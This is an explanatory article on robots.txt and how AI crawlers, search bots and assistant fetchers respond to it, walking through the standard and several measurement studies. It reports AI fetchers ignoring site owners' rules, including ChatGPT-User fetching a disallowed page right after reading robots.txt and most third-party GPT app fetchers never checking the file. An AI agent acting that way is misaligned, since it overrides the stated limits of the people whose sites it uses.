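# Do AI crawlers and agents obey robots.txt and other machine-readable rules?

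## How robots.txt and related signals work

robots.txt is a plain text file at the root of a website in which the site's owner lists the paths that automated visitors may and may not request. Its formal name is the Robots Exclusion Protocol. The visitors it addresses are mainly crawlers, programs that move through the web by following links and download the pages they find. Search engines have long relied on crawlers to build their indexes. AI companies now run crawlers as well, to gather text and images for training models, and their chat assistants fetch further pages while they answer a user's question.

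Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary, but many site owners now rely on the file. OpenAI announced the name of its training crawler, GPTBot, in August 2023, which let site owners list it in the file. A year later, 35.7% of the world's 1,000 largest websites disallowed GPTBot, up from 5% at launch (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining robots.txt*). Researchers can measure whether such requests have any effect, though less easily than one might expect. Their findings also bear on how far anyone can govern increasingly autonomous software by publishing rules and trusting its operators to follow them.

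### Origins

Robots.txt was created to deal with badly behaved robots. According to The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994), some robots in 1993 and 1994 swamped servers with rapid requests or fetched the same files repeatedly. Others went into unsuitable parts of sites, such as endless trees of generated pages, or scripts that recorded a vote whenever something loaded them. Martijn Koster, then at the British software company Nexor, proposed that each site keep a single file of instructions that a robot could find with one request. Rijo dates the proposal to February 1994, but Koster's announcement that July, *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994), mentions a version from 1993.

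The robots mailing list reached a consensus on robots.txt on 30 June 1994, and Koster reported that most robots in operation already used the method or had promised to support it soon. The people who agreed to the rule were thus largely those who wrote the robots. No standards body backed them, and the 1994 text describes the arrangement as "not enforced by anybody".

In 1996, Koster's *RFC, draft 1* gave a tighter specification and added an Allow rule to the original Disallow, but it did not become an official standard. Developers interpreted the 1994 text in somewhat different ways for 25 years, according to Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019). In 2019, Google and Koster took the protocol to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which issues the internet's technical standards. The result, RFC 9309, appeared in September 2022 as *Robots Exclusion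 Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022). Koster's three co-authors all worked at Google. The RFC kept the core of the 1994 rules and added instructions for errors and caching.

"Robots Exclusion Protocol" (RFC 9309), the standard for robots.txt, states that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". A server with password protection checks each request and refuses those without the right credentials. With robots.txt, the crawler does the checking itself before it sends a request. If it skips the check, the server sends the page as usual. The standard also warns that the file is public, so anyone can read the list of disallowed paths. It advises owners who need to control access to use a proper security measure, such as a login.

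Site owners who don't want to rely on crawlers complying voluntarily can use active blocking, which means refusing to serve a visitor. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo et al., 2025) describes how a site may return an error, show a puzzle meant for humans, or feed the crawler fake content. Each method requires the site to recognise the crawler first.

### Reading a file step by step

Suppose that www.example.org serves this file:

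```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: Googlebot
Disallow: /archive/
Allow: /archive/free/

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
Disallow: /*.pdf$
Crawl-delay: 10
```

A crawler that conforms to RFC 9309 first requests /robots.txt from the top level of the host. The file applies only to that host, so shop.example.org would need a separate file from example.org.

The crawler then looks for the group that lists its name, ignoring capitalization. Each group starts with one or more user-agent lines, followed by rules. The same name should appear in the crawler's user-agent string, the text that identifies a visitor in each request. GPTBot's string, for example, contains "GPTBot/1.3" alongside old browser terms. GPTBot therefore follows the first group in the example, which contains the rule "Disallow: /". Every path on the site begins with a slash, so this rule disallows the whole site for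 GPTBot. ClaudeBot, the training crawler of the AI company Anthropic, finds no group with its name and uses the one marked with an asterisk. If the file had neither, no rules would apply to ClaudeBot.

A crawler that has its own group ignores the asterisk group altogether, which site owners can easily overlook. Googlebot, Google's search crawler, is therefore allowed to fetch everything under /drafts/, which the owner probably did not intend. To keep Googlebot out, the owner would have to repeat the /drafts/ line in Googlebot's group. Researchers who count violations also need to check which group applies to each crawler, or they will record violations of rules that did not apply.

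The crawler then compares the path of the page it wants with every rule in its group, starting from the first character, and applies the longest rule that matches. For Googlebot, the page /archive/free/1999.html matches two rules, /archive/ (9 characters) and /archive/free/ (14 characters). The longer one is an Allow, so Googlebot may fetch the page. It may not fetch /archive/1999.html, which matches only the Disallow, but it may fetch /about.html, which matches no rule. The order of the lines makes no difference. If an Allow and a Disallow are equivalent, the crawler should follow the Allow.

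Within a path, an asterisk stands for any sequence of characters and a dollar sign marks the end of the address. Under this file, ClaudeBot may not fetch /reports/2025.pdf but may fetch /reports/2025.pdf?page=2, because the second address continues after ".pdf".

A crawler may keep a copy of robots.txt instead of downloading it again before every page, but it should not use that copy for more than 24 hours unless the file has become unreachable. If a site owner disallows a page at noon on Monday, a crawler can keep fetching it until noon on Tuesday and still conform. Google says it generally keeps its copy for up to 24 hours, and longer in some situations.

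If a server answers a request for robots.txt with an error code between 400 and 499, such as 404 ("not found"), the crawler may fetch anything on the site. This range includes 403 ("forbidden"), so by the letter of the standard, a crawler may try any page on a server that refuses all its requests, including the one for robots.txt. If the code is between 500 and 599, or the connection fails, the crawler must assume that the owner has disallowed everything. After a long outage, for which the RFC gives 30 days as an example, it may treat the file as missing or keep using an old copy.

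IETF documents use MUST for a requirement and SHOULD for a strong recommendation, which a programmer may depart from for good reason. Following the right group is a MUST, while the 24-hour limit is only a SHOULD NOT. These words define how a conforming crawler behaves, but they don't oblige anyone to run one.

### Signals outside the standard

The last line of the example, "Crawl-delay: 10", means that a crawler should wait ten seconds between requests. Crawl-delay is not part of RFC 9309, which lets crawlers read or ignore extra lines. Bing has documented its support for Crawl-delay since 2009, Rijo notes, whereas Google ignores it. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Clarified Support For Robots.txt Fields With Tiny Change* (2024) reports that Google updated its documentation to state this explicitly.

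Zyte, a company that sells scraping services, found Crawl-delay on 1,373 of 11,100 sites, or about 12%. Gary Illyes of Google, who co-wrote the RFC, looked at data from the HTTP Archive, a project that tracks how websites are built. He called the drop in use after the user-agent, allow and disallow directives "extremely drastic", Search Engine Journal reported in April 2026. A blog post, *Being a Polite Crawler on the Web*, warns that the requested delay can run to hours or days, and suggests capping it at two minutes or more.

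Crawl-delay sets a crawler's pace in advance. An overloaded server can also signal a crawler to slow down through the status code, the three-digit number sent with every response. Code 429 means "too many requests", and 503 means the service is temporarily unavailable. Either may come with a Retry-After header, which specifies how long to wait before the next request. According to PPC Land's *Google updates crawling infrastructure documentation with new technical details*, Google's crawlers slow down automatically when they receive a 429, 500 or 503. A crawler that ignores the signal doesn't get the page from that request, but it can try again immediately.

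Another header, Cache-Control, can include a max-age value, which gives the number of seconds the owner expects a page to stay the same. A crawler that uses this value can avoid an unnecessary download for itself and the site. Google suggests that owners set it to help crawlers decide when to return. Google's own crawlers use the ETag and Last-Modified headers to check whether a page has changed since their last visit.

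All of these signals are about fetching. Many owners who object to AI companies care more about how their work is used afterwards, and the signals for that are newer and less developed. The art platform DeviantArt proposed "noai" and "noimageai", opt-out signals that a site places as tags in a page's code to declare that its content should not be used for AI training. A crawler has to download the page before it can read the tags, so they cannot prevent the download. Hardly any large sites use them. Liu and colleagues checked the 10,000 most popular domains in October 2024 and found noai on 17 of them and noimageai on 16. Spawning AI has introduced ai.txt, a separate file for programs to check when they download media for training. The IETF is also working on a common vocabulary for preferences about AI use.

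Site owners can put the name Google-Extended on a user-agent line in robots.txt to tell Google whether it may use their pages for AI training. No crawler visits sites under that name, and Google fetches the pages under its existing crawler names. Liu and colleagues list two more names of this kind, Applebot-Extended and Webzio-Extended. An owner who disallows Google-Extended cannot tell from the server's records whether Google has honoured the request, because its visits look the same either way.

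### Kinds of visitor

To write rules for specific bots, a site owner has to know what each one does. The main distinction is between programs that collect pages in advance and programs that act on a user's request.

A training crawler collects pages in bulk to train AI models. GPTBot does this for OpenAI, ClaudeBot for Anthropic, and CCBot for Common Crawl, a non-profit whose archive many AI developers use. A search crawler builds the index from which a search engine, often an AI one, picks its sources. OpenAI's search crawler is OAI-SearchBot, and Perplexity's is PerplexityBot. A newspaper might want to allow search crawlers, which can bring it readers, but block training crawlers. Because OpenAI's crawlers have separate names, site owners can set different rules for OAI-SearchBot and GPTBot.

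A user-triggered fetcher, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT-User or Anthropic's Claude-User, retrieves a page because a person asked an AI assistant something. OpenAI warns that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a user initiated the action. Google says its own user-triggered fetchers generally ignore robots.txt for the same reason. People disagree about whether RFC 9309 was meant to cover such programs.

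A browser agent operates a web browser for a user by clicking, typing and reading pages. Google added one, called Google-Agent, to its documentation on 20 March 2026, according to Google's *Changelog*. The agent's user-agent string is Chrome's with the name Google-Agent and a link inserted. Without these additions, it would be the same as the string of a person using Chrome.

These types are less distinct than their names suggest. OpenAI says it does not directly train on pages its assistant fetches, but Liu and colleagues point out that the text could still end up in training data if the company trains on its users' conversations. They add that site owners cannot verify companies' promises about search crawlers either. A company may also have different policies for different crawlers. Google says its ordinary crawlers always respect robots.txt on automatic crawls, while AdsBot, which works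 for its advertising business, ignores the asterisk group with the publisher's permission.

### What compliance can mean

With this many signals and visitors, the claim that a crawler "complies with robots.txt" may refer to quite different things. At least five questions are worth keeping apart:

- Does the visitor read the file? The origin log, the record a website's own server keeps of every request, shows whether a visitor has asked for /robots.txt. A gap of a few hours proves little, since the visitor may hold a valid copy or another machine of the same company may have fetched one.
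- Does it avoid disallowed pages? The origin log can settle this as well, provided that the researcher applies the right group and leaves a day for old copies to expire.
- Does it keep to the requested pace? The gaps between requests give an answer, but it depends on whether one counts each machine separately or the company's whole fleet. Google designs its crawlers to run on thousands of machines at once.
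- Does it respect limits on use? A server has no record of what a company does with a page after the download. Evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as a model's output or a company's own disclosures.
- Does it identify itself truthfully?

A crawler or agent can pass one of these tests and fail another. ChatGPT-User may identify itself correctly and then fetch a page that robots.txt disallows. An undeclared crawler, presenting itself as an ordinary browser, may happen to fetch only permitted pages. Another program might download robots.txt every hour and ignore it. A single percentage for "compliance" will hide most of these differences.

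Truthful identification is important because the RFC relies on crawlers using stable names to match them to groups of rules. Researchers also can't hold a company responsible for any other failure until they know that the company sent the request.

### Working out who is visiting

Attribution, or tying a request to a company or system, usually starts with the user-agent string, which is easy to read but also easy to fake. Anyone can write a program that sends the name of OpenAI's GPTBot in this string, a practice known as spoofing, and a crawler can just as easily send Chrome's name. A count based on strings alone may therefore attribute an impostor's visits to OpenAI and miss visits that a company made under another name.

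Internet addresses are harder to forge, because the server sends its reply to the address the request came from. Some companies, including OpenAI for GPTBot, publish the addresses their crawlers use, so a researcher can check a request against the list. Google also supports checks through reverse DNS, a lookup that turns an address back into a host name. When Liu and colleagues drew up their table of 24 AI-related names, three were control names like Google-Extended, and only nine of the other 21 had published addresses. The twelve without them included ClaudeBot, PerplexityBot and ByteDance's Bytespider.

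Where no address list exists, researchers can look up the ASN, the number of the network to which an address belongs. A visitor that claims to be GPTBot but comes from a home broadband provider is suspect. But thousands of unrelated customers share the networks of the big cloud companies, so a request from Amazon's cloud may have come from almost anyone. An address check can confirm that a visitor claiming to be GPTBot is GPTBot, but it can't rule out that a request from an unlisted address came from OpenAI.

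A researcher can link some requests to an assistant by creating a page at an address that appears nowhere else and giving the address only to that assistant. Any request for the page then very probably has some connection with the assistant, regardless of the name or network the requester uses. This method works best for systems that a researcher can prompt directly, and it fails if the address leaks, for instance through a browser extension or a shared link. It also doesn't show whether the assistant's company or a supplier sent the request. Some operators have begun to sign their requests cryptographically, which would make a declared identity much harder to fake.

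### Measurements before the AI crawlers

Researchers were studying robots.txt well before AI companies began crawling the web at today's scale. In *A Large-Scale Study of Robots.txt*, Sun, Zhuang and Giles (2007) examined 7,593 websites, including education, government and news sites. They assumed that ethical robots, including many commercial ones, follow the file. They also noted that a search engine can break the rules unintentionally, because if it keeps an old copy of the file, it may fetch pages that the owner has since disallowed. RFC 9309 introduced its 24-hour limit on cached copies 15 years later.

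Two of the three authors later studied the conduct of the crawlers themselves in *Measuring the web crawler ethics* (Giles, Sun and Councill, 2010), a two-page paper for the World Wide Web conference. The title presents obedience as a matter of ethics, which fits a protocol that had no official standard at the time and nobody to enforce it.

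## Test websites that disallowed every AI crawler

A direct way to test crawlers is to put up a website, disallow everything on it and see what they fetch. Liu and colleagues at the University of California San Diego and the University of Chicago did this from September 2024 to March 2025. They presented the results at the Internet Measurement Conference in October 2025.

Liu and colleagues built two simple sites with text, images and links. One site's robots.txt disallowed everything through the asterisk group, and the other's disallowed each AI crawler by name. Testing both forms makes sense because some crawlers follow only rules that name them, but Liu and colleagues give only combined results. To attract visitors, they linked to both sites from pages they controlled, including personal websites.

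### Crawlers that came uninvited

Nine AI crawlers visited unprompted during the six months. Seven complied: Amazonbot, Applebot, CCBot, ClaudeBot, GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot and Meta's training crawler, Meta-ExternalAgent. An experiment on a university's website produced a conflicting result for Applebot. Bytespider, the training crawler of TikTok's owner ByteDance, downloaded robots.txt but ignored it.

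ChatGPT-User visited once and did not read the file. It is supposed to fetch a page only when a user asks for it, and the researchers had not asked. They checked that the IP address and user-agent string belonged to OpenAI, but could not explain the visit. Perhaps someone else had found the link and given it to ChatGPT.

ByteDance and Anthropic did not publish their crawlers' IP addresses. The team checked visits under those crawlers' names by searching the web for other reports of the same user-agent string coming from the same block of addresses. This would expose someone casually faking a crawler's name, but it is weaker evidence than a company's own list. This matters most for ByteDance's Bytespider, the only training crawler that the team accused of ignoring the rules.

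### Assistants that the researchers sent

In November 2024, the team also asked AI assistants to visit the two sites. The built-in fetchers of ChatGPT and Meta's assistant both requested robots.txt, which disallowed them, and fetched nothing else.

According to Meta's documentation, its fetcher should have identified itself as Meta-ExternalFetcher, but the logs contained only FacebookExternalHit and Meta-ExternalAgent. Liu and colleagues concluded that Meta used these two names both for collecting training data and for answering users. A site owner could not have used the names to allow the assistant but block the training crawler.

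The results were much worse for fetchers that other companies run for ChatGPT. OpenAI's store offers GPT apps, which are versions of ChatGPT that outside developers have adapted to particular tasks. Some retrieve web pages through a third party's server. For example, an app called WebG passes the request to mixerbox.com, which fetches the page. The site owner sees a visit from a company they may not recognize.

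To find these fetchers, the team took the top 5,000 apps listed on the website GPTStore. A script used two differently worded prompts to tell each app to fetch a page on one of the test sites, and the team checked the server log for a matching request. They noted which domain the app had contacted and which internet address the request had come from. The team counted fetchers as one if they shared an address or a registered domain name, so a service behind dozens of apps appears only once. This left 23 fetchers, an approximate count because unrelated developers can share a cloud address and one developer can use several domains.

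Only one of the 23 read robots.txt and complied. Another requested the file incorrectly because of a bug, one usually did not request it, and the other 20 never did. Liu and colleagues conclude that most AI assistant crawlers do not respect robots.txt. That is true by number of fetchers, but counting this way gives an obscure app's fetcher the same weight as ChatGPT's own, which complied in this test and presumably served far more people.

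The developers of the 20 fetchers may have been neglectful more than defiant. A developer has to deliberately add a robots.txt check to a tool that downloads a single page, and the tool works just as well without it. Site owners can do little about this through robots.txt. They are unlikely to know the names of such fetchers, so only an asterisk group would cover them, and that has no effect on a program that never requests the file.

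### Promises and practice

Liu and colleagues also looked up what each company had said about its crawlers. Without the control names, their table covers 21 crawlers:

| Company's documentation | Complied | Did not comply | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the crawler respects robots.txt | Amazonbot, Applebot, CCBot, ChatGPT-User, ClaudeBot, GPTBot | None | FacebookBot, Kangaroo Bot, OAI-SearchBot, omgili, PerplexityBot |
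| Says it does not | None | None | Meta-ExternalFetcher |
| No statement found | Meta-ExternalAgent | Bytespider | AI2Bot, anthropic-ai, Claude-Web, cohere-ai, Diffbot, Timpibot, YouBot |

The text lists OAI-SearchBot among the seven crawlers that visited and complied, but the table does not. The table also leaves out ChatGPT-User's unexplained visit. Apart from that visit, the team did not observe any company breaking a promise to comply. Bytespider ignored the site owners' request, but Liu and colleagues found no statement from ByteDance that it would comply. The experiment confirmed the promised behavior for about half of the crawlers whose companies had made a promise, and produced no evidence about most of the rest.

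New, small sites draw few visitors, and these tests can't show whether a crawler that never came obeys robots.txt. PerplexityBot, for example, did not visit, so the tests don't reveal how it treats the sites it does crawl.

Even for the crawlers that visited, a violation is easier to establish than compliance. A single fetched page shows that a crawler ignored the rule, but a crawler that reads robots.txt and leaves may have obeyed it or might not have crawled such an obscure site anyway. Liu and colleagues do not describe a comparison site with an open robots.txt, which would have helped distinguish these explanations. The active test is stronger in this respect because the researchers had just asked ChatGPT and Meta's assistant for a page, which gave both a reason to fetch it.

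The test sites also had little content of value to AI companies. A company that obeys robots.txt on a page of sample text might be more likely to ignore it for a newspaper's archive. The team identified AI crawlers by their declared names, so they would have missed any undeclared crawler posing as Chrome.

### Blocking crawlers instead of asking them

Liu and colleagues estimated how many site owners use active blocking by visiting the 10,000 most popular websites of October 2024 with an automated browser. They first presented it as ordinary Chrome, then as ClaudeBot and anthropic-ai, two names associated with Anthropic. They counted a site as blocking if it served its page to Chrome but returned an error or a block page to the Anthropic names.

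The researchers chose to imitate Anthropic's crawlers because Anthropic had not published a list of their IP addresses, so sites would probably identify them by name. A site that wanted to block GPTBot could check for OpenAI's IP addresses instead, and would then not react to a researcher who only used GPTBot's name.

In all, 1,433 sites, or 14%, blocked both names. The true share is probably higher, because the team could draw no conclusion about another 1,487 sites, which turned away the automated browser even when it posed as Chrome. Among the sites they could test, about 17% blocked both names.

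Only 35 of the 1,433 blocking sites also had explicit rules for these crawlers in robots.txt. Liu and colleagues infer that many sites restrict AI crawlers only by blocking them. Some owners may not have chosen to block them, however. The researchers note that commercial bot-detection services can be opaque, and customers may not know which names the services block.

News sites combine the two methods more often. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) reports a similar test on news sites with a good record for accuracy. Of these sites, 16.9% blocked both Anthropic names, and nearly half of those also disallowed them in robots.txt. Publishers with articles to protect have more reason than most site owners to use both methods.

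Liu and colleagues also examined a blocking option from Cloudflare, a company that relays and protects traffic for many websites. Cloudflare did not publish which crawlers the option covered, so the team turned it on for their own site and sent requests under hundreds of different names. The option blocked 17 AI-related names but let Applebot and OAI-SearchBot through. Of 1,875 popular Cloudflare sites whose setting the team could determine, 107 (5.7%) had turned it on. In UC San Diego's *How Can Visual Artists Protect Their Work from AI Crawlers?*, Elisa Luo, one of the researchers, said she hoped providers would be more open about what their tools cover.

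That low figure dates from before July 2025, when Cloudflare moved to block AI crawlers by default, according to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026).

Blocking a crawler's requests cannot replace robots.txt when the crawler serves more than one purpose. A site that blocks Googlebot keeps its pages out of Google's AI training but may also disappear from Google's search results. To opt out of training alone, the owner has to let Googlebot in and disallow Google-Extended in robots.txt. The same applies to Applebot and Applebot-Extended.

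More than a third of classified crawler requests come from such mixed-use bots, according to *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a consent and payment protocol.

### How publishers write their rules

Compliance with robots.txt only helps site owners if the file expresses what they want. In *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance* (2025 Conference on Computer and Communications Security), Cui, Zha and colleagues studied both compliance and the contents of the files. On 11 April 2024, they collected robots.txt files from 582,281 of the web's million most popular domains and looked for 18 bots that they linked to language models. About 7% of the files named at least one of these bots, and 2.3% named GPTBot.

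More recently, in August and September 2025, 10.6% of the top million sites disallowed GPTBot completely and 9.1% disallowed ClaudeBot, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025).

Cui and colleagues also tracked the robots.txt files of 558 popular domains through archived copies from January 2023 to April 2025. Site owners can react quickly to a crawler once they are told its name. Among the sites that added GPTBot, half did so within 27 days of its announcement. For anthropic-ai, which Anthropic had not documented, the median was 209 days from its first sighting.

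Liu and colleagues counted 484 popular sites that removed explicit restrictions on GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024. Many belonged to publishers that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI, including Condé Nast and Dotdash Meredith. These publishers seem to have used the restriction partly as a bargaining position.

Some robots.txt rules do not have the effect the website owners intended. Cui and colleagues found 74 files that used "Disallow: *" instead of the standard "Disallow: /". Python's standard robots.txt parser treats that line as allowing everything. One of the files was weather.com's, which was apparently meant to exclude GPTBot. At mashable.com, someone had inserted groups for GPTBot and Google-Extended in the middle of the group of rules for all crawlers. The rules below the insertion then applied to Google-Extended instead, and one of them allowed it to fetch certain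 numbered pages.

Liu and colleagues estimated that a parser from an earlier study misread about 10% of robots.txt files. The earlier study's researchers corrected the parser after hearing from Liu's team.

Other robots.txt files are valid but disallow only some AI crawlers. Cui and colleagues found 1,583 domains, including the academic publisher Elsevier's, that fully disallowed GPTBot but gave full access to Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot. Text from these sites could therefore reach OpenAI through Common Crawl's archive without a visit from GPTBot.

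A site's legal terms may also contradict its robots.txt. Cui and colleagues checked 98 domains whose terms prohibited AI training. Of these, 43 disallowed GPTBot entirely, and 18 gave full access to all 13 training-related bots in the study. None disallowed all 13. After adding ten news sites to the sample, the team found pages from 75 of the 108 domains in FineWeb, a public training dataset built from Common Crawl's archive. A crawler that obeyed robots.txt could have collected many of those pages.

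Individual creators often don't know about robots.txt or cannot edit it. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists and found that 59% had never heard of the file. Of the artists who had just learned about it, 75% said they would be likely to use it. The researchers also examined 1,182 artists' websites, most of which used hosting services that do not let customers edit robots.txt. Squarespace offers a switch that disallows AI crawlers, but only 49 of the 293 artists who used the service had turned it on. An empty robots.txt is therefore poor evidence that a website's owner consents to AI crawling.

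### Signs that AI companies used disallowed pages

Cui and colleagues looked for violations in three ways. First, they tested whether language models had memorized text from sites that disallow AI companies' bots. They gave a model one sentence from an article, asked it to produce the next, and compared its answer with the actual next sentence using ROUGE-L. This measure is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, and a score of 1 is a perfect match. They treated scores above 0.83 as a likely sign of memorization.

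They set this threshold with OPT, an open model whose training data is public. In that trial, no sentence from outside the training data passed. They then tested several other models on 1,796 sentences from disallowed sites. Of these, 112 passed with Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, 95 with Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, 65 with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and 33 with Cohere's Command-R. These figures from the paper's table add up to 305, but its text gives a total of 382.

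The matches suggest memorization. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, reproduced a sentence about American football players almost word for word, including a stray formatting tag. But the prompts for these four models listed words from the real next sentence and required the model to use them, which can bring its output closer to the original even if it hasn't memorized the text.

A bigger problem is that all 1,796 sentences were published before 10 May 2023. OpenAI announced GPTBot that August, and Google announced Google-Extended in September, so both companies could have collected the text before site owners could disallow these names. Cui and colleagues also acknowledge that a model developer may have got the text through a licence or from a company that resells web data. The test gives some reason to think models contain text from sites that now object to AI training, but it cannot show that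 a crawler broke a rule.

In the second test, in May 2024, the researchers asked ChatGPT about current prices and rankings on five websites that disallowed ChatGPT-User, including Amazon and Billboard. Between 36% and 60% of the answers were exactly right, depending on the site. Cui and colleagues take this as proof that ChatGPT-User had visited the sites. That is hard to establish without the sites' own logs, because other pages repeat music charts and prices, and a search engine that the site does allow may have supplied the information.

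The third test avoided this difficulty because the researchers ran the server. Their robots.txt let ChatGPT-User fetch everything except one directory, and they asked ChatGPT to summarise a page inside it. The log for 28 March 2025 contains two requests from the same address within the same second, in which ChatGPT-User downloaded robots.txt and then fetched the disallowed page. It had just received the current file, so an outdated copy cannot explain the second request. At the time, OpenAI told site owners in its documentation that they could use robots.txt to opt out of visits by ChatGPT-User.

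Four months earlier, in Liu and colleagues' active test, ChatGPT-User had read robots.txt and stayed away. OpenAI may have changed the program between the two tests. Liu and colleagues also disallowed whole sites, while Cui and colleagues disallowed a single directory, so the program may have misread the more specific rule. One of the tests logged only one visit, which makes it difficult to choose between these explanations. Chen, Canini and colleagues report in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) that ChatGPT-User did not request robots.txt at all in tests from September to November 2026, so both earlier results are now out of date.

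## Four robots.txt files on one university site

The owner of a busy, established website can change its robots.txt and see whether the crawlers that already visit change their behavior. *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) reports what happened when researchers at Duke University did this on one of the university's sites. The paper appeared at the same conference as Liu and colleagues' paper.

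The team's logs covered 36 websites and about 3.9 million requests, and 130 bots identified themselves in them by name. For the experiment, the researchers chose one busy site and gave it four robots.txt files in turn, each for two weeks:

- The baseline file had few restrictions.
- The crawl-delay file asked bots to wait 30 seconds between requests.
- The restricted-paths file allowed most bots to fetch only pages under /page-data.
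- The full-disallow file told most bots to fetch nothing.

The university asked the team to exempt some bots from the two strictest files, presumably so that the site would stay in search results. The full-disallow file lists eight bot names, including Googlebot, Microsoft's bingbot and Baidu's BaiduSpider, in separate groups that let them fetch nearly everything. These exemptions affect several of the results.

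Traffic was steady, with between 111,206 and 119,399 visits under each file by 75 to 87 bots with known names. The researchers left out bots that made fewer than five requests under any of the files, and their table of individual results has 28 rows.

The experiment shows how bots respond to an unusually long crawl delay of 30 seconds. Among sites that set a delay, 44.6% ask for 10 seconds and only 4.8% for 30, according to Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026). Duke Libraries ask people who crawl their pages to wait at least 10 seconds between requests.

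### Three compliance ratios

Kim and colleagues gave each bot a compliance ratio between 0 and 1 for each file, using a different formula each time:

```
crawl delay      = gaps of 30 seconds or more / all gaps
restricted paths = requests for robots.txt or /page-data / all requests
full disallow    = requests for robots.txt / all requests
```

A gap is the time between one request and the next. The researchers measured gaps separately for each combination of internet address, network and user-agent string, then grouped the results by bot. Requests for robots.txt always count as compliant, because a crawler has to read the file to learn the rules.

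Suppose that an invented crawler, ExampleBot, sends ten requests from three addresses, A, B and C:

| Time | Address | Path |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | A | /robots.txt |
| 10:00:05 | B | /page-data/labs.json |
| 10:00:40 | A | /page-data/home.json |
| 10:00:45 | B | /research/ |
| 10:00:50 | A | /people/ |
| 10:01:20 | B | /robots.txt |
| 10:01:30 | A | /page-data/news.json |
| 10:02:10 | A | /news/ |
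| 10:02:15 | A | /events/ |
| 10:05:00 | C | /contact/ |

Address A made six requests, with gaps of 40, 10, 40, 40 and 5 seconds. Three of those five gaps are long enough to comply with the crawl delay. Both of address B's gaps, 40 and 35 seconds, are also long enough. Address C made a single request, so it has no gaps, and Kim and colleagues count it as one instance of compliance. Pooling the three addresses gives a crawl-delay compliance rate of (3 + 2 + 1) / (5 + 2 + 1) = 0.75.

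Two of the ten requests were for robots.txt and three for pages under /page-data, so the restricted-paths ratio is 5/10 = 0.5. The full-disallow ratio is 2/10 = 0.2.

ExampleBot's score has fallen from 0.75 to 0.2, although its behavior is the same in all three calculations. Any request that counts as compliant under full disallow also counts under restricted paths, so a crawler that ignores robots.txt and always behaves the same way can never score higher under full disallow than under restricted paths. It will score lower if it ever fetches anything under /page-data.

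The full-disallow ratio also depends on how often a bot reads robots.txt. A crawler that fetches 20 disallowed pages and reads the file 20 times scores 0.5, while one that fetches the same 20 pages but reads the file once scores 1/21, or about 0.05. A score of 1 means the bot fetched no pages, but a score of 0.4 does not mean it obeyed 40% of the time.

### Fast crawlers with slow addresses

Because gaps are measured separately for each address, a crawler that spreads its requests across many addresses can score perfectly while sending requests to the site very frequently. Suppose a crawler uses 60 addresses, each sending one request a minute, and its operator staggers them so that the site receives one request every second. Every gap at each address is 60 seconds, so the crawler scores a perfect 1. It would make 3,600 requests in an hour, while a single visitor that waited 30 seconds between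 requests would make about 120.

The rule for single visits allows even faster crawling. If a company sends 100 requests in one second, each from a different address used only once, the formula counts them as 100 instances of compliance.

ExampleBot shows the same effect on a small scale. In a single sequence, its ten requests are 5, 35, 5, 5, 30, 10, 40, 5 and 165 seconds apart. Only four of the nine gaps are long enough, so the ratio drops from 0.75 to 0.44.

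Neither way of counting is clearly correct. A company could read Crawl-delay as a limit on each machine, and counting single visits as compliant is reasonable for a bot that really visits only once. But an owner who asks for a delay usually wants to protect a server, which has to handle the requests from all of a bot's addresses combined. A bot with a high crawl-delay score can still put a heavy load on that server.

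### What bots do without being asked

Some bots visit so rarely that they would leave 30 seconds between requests anyway. Kim and colleagues therefore calculated every ratio for the baseline period too, and tested whether the bot's score had changed by more than chance would explain. They used a z-test for a difference in proportions. In its usual form:

```
z = (p1 - p0) / sqrt( p × (1 - p) × (1/n1 + 1/n0) )
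```

Here p0 and p1 are the compliance ratios under the baseline and the new file, n0 and n1 are the numbers of gaps or requests behind them, and p is the ratio for both periods combined. Suppose a bot leaves a long enough gap 300 times out of 500 under the baseline (0.60) and 350 times out of 500 under the crawl-delay file (0.70). Then z is about 3.3, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in a thousand. With 30 out of 50 and 35 out of 50, the ratios are the same but z is about 1.05, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

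The test assumes that each gap or request is independent of the others. But crawlers often work in bursts, and one burst can add hundreds of short gaps, so a change can look more certain than it is. The researchers also ran the four files one after another on a single site. If a company altered its crawler in the same two weeks, that change would look like an effect of robots.txt.

Even so, the baseline matters a great deal for crawl delay, because many bots complied by default. The crawler run by BrightEdge, a company that sells analysis of search rankings, scored 1.000 under the crawl-delay file without ever reading it. Applebot scored 0.841, although Apple states that Applebot does not follow crawl-delay. Apple added that statement later, as Search Engine Roundtable reported, so the policy may have been different during the experiment. But a crawler can evidently score well on this measure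 for reasons unrelated to the directive.

### Results for individual bots

Kim and colleagues' main conclusion is that bots are less likely to comply with stricter directives. Their averages fall from 0.618 for crawl delay to 0.314 for restricted paths and 0.261 for full disallow. The results for individual bots are much more varied:

| Bot | Crawl delay | Restricted paths | Full disallow |
|---|---|---|---|
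| Amazonbot | 0.973 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ClaudeBot | 0.480 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| GPTBot | 0.634 | 0.305 | 1.000 |
| ChatGPT-User | 0.910 | 0.131 | 1.000 |
| PerplexityBot | 0.933 | 0.900 | 0.202 |
| Applebot | 0.841 | 0.444 | 0.043 |
| Bytespider | 0.398 | 0.000 | 0.028 |
| Headless Chrome | 0.036 | 0.278 | 0.011 |
| Average for all bots | 0.618 | 0.314 | 0.261 |

The first four bots in the table complied fully with the strictest rule, requesting only robots.txt once the site disallowed everything. ClaudeBot's weakest result was for crawl delay, where its score did not differ significantly from the baseline. Anthropic now says that its bots support Crawl-delay and respect it "where appropriate", which leaves the company some discretion over a 30-second delay.

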